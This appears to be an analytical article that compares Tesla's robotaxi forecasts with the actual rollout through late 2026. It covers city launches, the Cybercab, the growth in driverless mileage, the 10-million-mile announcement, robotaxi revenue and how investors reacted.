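The July 2025 forecast was the furthest off. Austin and the Bay Area together have about 10 million people, or roughly 3 percent of the US population, and Tesla served only parts of each. Musk had said the forecast was subject to regulatory approval. Regulation helps explain why Tesla used human drivers in California, but not why it was absent from Dallas and Houston, since Texas required no authorisation for driverless taxis until May 2026.

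Electrek mentioned a five-city plan for the first half of 2026 that Tesla had already pushed back. The five cities were probably Phoenix, Las Vegas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, which the first-quarter update listed as "Preparations Underway". Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported launches in the three Florida cities in July, so those were only weeks late. Phoenix and Las Vegas remained in preparation. Neither was on the list of cities that Kothari published on November 19, although Nevada had approved paid rides in August.

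In April 2026, Musk said he hoped Tesla's robotaxi service would be in a dozen states by the end of the year. In mid-November it was in the same three states it had been in since July, and Tesla would have had to enter nine more in six weeks to reach a dozen.

He also guessed in April that Tesla would release the driverless software to car owners in the fourth quarter. By November, Tesla was inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for private use, which would require a $299 monthly subscription, according to Kothari. That offer is different from a software update for cars people already own.

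### Dallas and Houston after May

Tesla's robotaxi service grew slowly in Dallas and Houston through the early summer. Robotaxi Tracker listed only seven active cars in Dallas and three in Houston when the two cities had their first reported crashes.

In late August, Tesla enlarged its Dallas service area. Sawyer Merritt, who posts about Tesla on X, compared the maps and calculated that the new area was 158 percent larger than the old one, or about 2.6 times its size. Musk reposted the comparison on August 29, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's Dallas Robotaxi Zone Is Now 158% Larger Than Before* (2026). If Tesla had not changed the boundary since April, the service area grew from 31 to about 80 square miles.

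24/7 Wall St. called the larger service area the clearest public signal yet that Tesla was expanding driverless service in Texas. But a company can enlarge its service area without adding cars, which makes customers wait longer.

Tesla's Houston service did not reach downtown until October 26, six months after the launch. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, reported that Tesla extended the zone from northwestern suburbs such as Jersey Village to downtown and Bellaire, a city southwest of the centre.

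Tesla had drawn the new zone in the shape of a rocket. Lambert complained that the company had designed a service area to make a joke and had only 34 driverless Model Ys to cover it. The shape suggests that Tesla wasn't opening every street as soon as its software could handle it. The company may have approved a larger area and then opened part of it.

The complaint about the number of cars is less convincing. Houston had one to three cars in April, or at least 8 square miles per car. Even if the new zone was four times as large, 34 cars would provide one for every 3 square miles. That is still few cars for the area, but customers probably had a better chance of getting a ride than in the spring.

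The Cybercab reached Dallas about November 19. Ashok Elluswamy had said it was coming "soon", according to CultureMap Dallas' *Tesla’s driverless Cybercabs are preparing to hit the roads in Dallas* (2026), published on October 13. The car carries only two passengers, so larger groups still needed a Model Y.

### The Cybercab and the other cities

Tesla told investors in April that the Cybercab would gradually replace the Model Y in the fleet and eventually become its most common vehicle. It started the Cybercab service in Austin on September 3, and Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported that dozens of the cars went onto the streets that day. The replacement was well under way in Texas by November, when Cybercabs made up more than half of Tesla's vehicles on the state register.

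The service also spread to more cities, mostly in states with few regulatory obstacles. By November 19, Tesla was serving Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida, according to Kothari. It also served the Bay Area, where its cars still had human drivers. That made eight metropolitan areas, counting Dallas and Fort Worth as one. Tesla had reached the lower end of its October 2025 forecast about 11 months late.

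Expansion did speed up. Tesla took ten months to expand from Austin to Dallas and Houston, then three months to reach three cities in Florida. On a July call, Elluswamy told investors that entering a new city took relatively little effort and that the time required would "trend towards zero" (AllMind, 2026). The Florida launches support his claim about effort, but the delays in Phoenix and Las Vegas show that the time required was not yet close to zero.

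Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Robotaxi Tracker listed more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis by early December. As with the site's earlier counts, not all of them were necessarily carrying passengers on any given day. Tesla had just extended its Austin zone to two northern suburbs, Round Rock and Cedar Park, and planned to put Cybercabs into service in Miami on December 10.

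### How fast the mileage grew

Mileage is probably the best measure of growth, because parked cars add nothing to it, but Tesla's early totals include trips with employees in the cars. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported in July that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car, so an employee was on board for about 85 percent of the distance. Tesla wrote in its first-quarter update that paid robotaxi miles had nearly doubled from the previous quarter, but that total included cars with human drivers in California.

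The driverless total then rose quickly, reaching almost 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) at the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article from the Chinese technology company Tencent. That was an eightfold increase in one quarter, or about 17 percent a week if the growth was steady. The July figure of 380,000 miles implies a similar rate.

This was faster than the "more than 10% a week" that Musk described on the July call. Elluswamy said then that he expected rapid growth to continue for the rest of the year, and it did continue through September.

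He also wrongly told investors on the same call that the only reported incidents were ones in which others hit stationary Teslas. By then Tesla had told NHTSA about the cars that hit a chain in Dallas and a tree stump in Houston.

### Ten million "autonomous" miles

On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. It gave no further details, such as how many of those miles it drove with passengers or in which cities. Kothari pointed out that the total might include trips with an employee supervising, or road tests from before paid rides began.

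The definition makes a large difference to how fast the service appears to have grown. Tesla's driverless total must have been a little over 3 million miles on October 18, since the cars had covered about 2 million by the end of September and drove 558,000 in the week to October 18 alone. There are three ways to get from there to 10 million by December 2:

- If every mile was driverless, the cars covered almost 7 million miles in under seven weeks. Weekly mileage would have had to keep growing by about 17 percent, as it did in the summer.
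- If Tesla also counted paid trips with an employee on board, about 2.1 million of the miles were already complete by July. If those cars continued at their average pace, driverless mileage needed to grow by only about 3 percent a week after mid-October.
- If test miles count too, the total is possible with no growth at all after mid-October.

Under the first explanation, the cars would have been driving about 1.5 million miles a week by early December. If all 1,300 cars on the tracker were running, each would have averaged about 165 miles a day. That is plausible for a busy taxi, but some of those cars were in the Bay Area with drivers, and others were probably idle. Tesla may also have had working cars that weren't on the tracker.

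The service probably grew somewhat, because Tesla was adding cars and territory throughout the autumn. But the announcement doesn't show that it kept growing at the summer's rate. Counting the Bay Area trips would also be hard to reconcile with Tesla's statements to California regulators that the cars there are not autonomous vehicles.

Kothari described Tesla's initial growth as substantially faster than Waymo's. Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year for the next 10 million, while Tesla announced its milestone less than 18 months after opening in Austin.

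The comparison makes Tesla look better than it should, because Waymo spent much of that decade developing its technology. Tesla did not count the years it had spent improving its software on customers' cars before June 2025. Waymo's later history is more relevant because it shows that a robotaxi company can grow quickly once its system works, and Tesla may now be at that point.

### What the service earned

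Tesla does not publish its robotaxi revenue. It counts it under "Services and other", along with revenue from used cars, charging, repairs and insurance. That whole category brought in $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

Riders who logged their trips in Dallas in the spring paid an average of $2.28 per mile. At that rate, Tesla would have collected roughly $5.7 million in fares for the 2.5 million paid miles driven in the 13 months through July. The whole company took in more than that every half hour, on average, in the second quarter. Fares in the Bay Area may have been much higher, but even three times the revenue would have made no visible difference to the company's results.

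The later growth was also small compared with Tesla's total revenue. If customers had paid $2.28 for every one of the 10 million miles, they would have paid about $23 million. Tesla's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was almost $79 billion.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating income | Operating income, change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $22.4 billion | $941 million | Up 136% |
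| Second quarter | $28.2 billion | $398 million | Down 57% |
| Third quarter | $28.0 billion | $718 million | Down 56% |

In *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, Lambert (2026) linked the fall in third-quarter operating income to higher spending on AI and Optimus. Research and development costs rose 69 percent to $2.76 billion, according to 苏. Tesla doesn't separate the robotaxi service's costs from those of its other projects, so outsiders can't calculate how much the service loses.

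In April 2025, Musk forecast that robotaxis would "move the financial needle a significant way" by the second half of 2026. The third-quarter results showed no such effect. Robotaxis could still contribute in the fourth quarter, but paid trips would have to increase enormously to matter at Tesla's size, and Musk had already lowered expectations for the year in April 2026.

The service may have helped Tesla indirectly, because seeing a car drive itself in Dallas could persuade someone to buy a Tesla, but nobody has measured how often it did. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's finance chief, said in July that FSD was one of the main reasons customers were interested in the cars. Active FSD subscriptions reached 1.74 million by the end of September, 67 percent more than a year earlier. The supervised software was also improving and reaching new countries at the time, which could explain some of that growth.

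### How investors reacted

Tesla's first-quarter profit beat expectations. Its shares rose sharply but briefly in after-hours trading on April 22, according to Michigan Public's *Tesla's making money. But it's planning to spend an awful lot more* (2026). Musk then opened the earnings call by talking about much higher spending. Taneja put the year's capital expenditure at more than $25 billion, to pay for factories, AI computing and Optimus as well as robotaxis. After the results, several analysts said the robotaxi expansion was slower than they had expected, Reuters reported.

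The reaction in July was much worse. On July 23, the day after the second-quarter results, Tesla's shares fell 14.3 percent to $320.72, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Analysts had asked about the slow robotaxi rollout on the earnings call, and The Standard described the answers from Musk and his team as guarded. But Sapariya (2026) found in *Tesla postQ* that profits had also fallen short of forecasts on several measures, and technology shares dropped that day, with Google losing 7 percent. It's impossible to say how much of the fall was due to robotaxis.

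Tesla's shares rose more than 5 percent on September 3, which the Associated Press attributed to hopes that the newly launched Cybercab would catch on quickly. The shares closed at $386.47 on October 21, about 30 percent above their July low. According to 苏, they fell more than 3 percent at one point in after-hours trading that evening, after Tesla published its third-quarter results.

The service was earning so little that investors were reacting mainly to what it might become, which made forecasts especially valuable to Tesla. Musk also has a personal interest in the size of the fleet. His pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of 1 million robotaxis in operation, according to Kothari. The 1,300 cars on the tracker in December were about 0.13 percent of that target.

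### Late, or slow at first and then fast?

By Tesla's own dates, the case that it failed to deliver is strong. It forecast service for half the country but served only parts of two metropolitan areas. Electrek wrote in May that the idea of Tesla quickly overtaking Waymo with its camera-only approach was "officially dead". Tesla had only 25 driverless cars in Texas at the time.

That verdict now looks premature. By October, Tesla was driving about as many miles as Waymo in Austin, and its total driverless mileage had been doubling every four or five weeks. Musk said in July that Tesla wanted to expand as fast as it could without hurting anyone, because even one injury would make headlines worldwide and prompt regulators to act against the company. By that explanation, Tesla expanded slowly in the spring because it was checking its software, and sped up once it had more confidence.

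The pattern fits this explanation, but Tesla may instead have had to keep the fleet small because the software wasn't good enough, while telling investors that a rapid expansion was close. Musk's dates were far too early under either explanation, and the two overlap because a company still validating its software does not yet know whether it is good enough.

High growth rates are also easier to achieve from a small base. Going from 3 cars to 34 in Houston took 31 more cars, while the same percentage increase from 1,300 would take more than 13,000. Tesla can probably build that many, since its Texas factory has the capacity to make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, or about 2,400 a week, although actual production may be much lower. Tesla will probably find it harder to show that the cars are safe in each new place, get permits outside Texas and Florida, and find space to clean and charge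 the cars.

Tesla's driverless cars would need to drive about seven times as many miles a week as they did in mid-October to match the 3.9 million that Waymo averaged in the spring. That would take until mid-January 2027 if their mileage grew 17 percent a week, or until March if it grew 10 percent. Waymo is growing too, and a fault that forced Tesla to take its cars off the road for even a few weeks would delay both dates.
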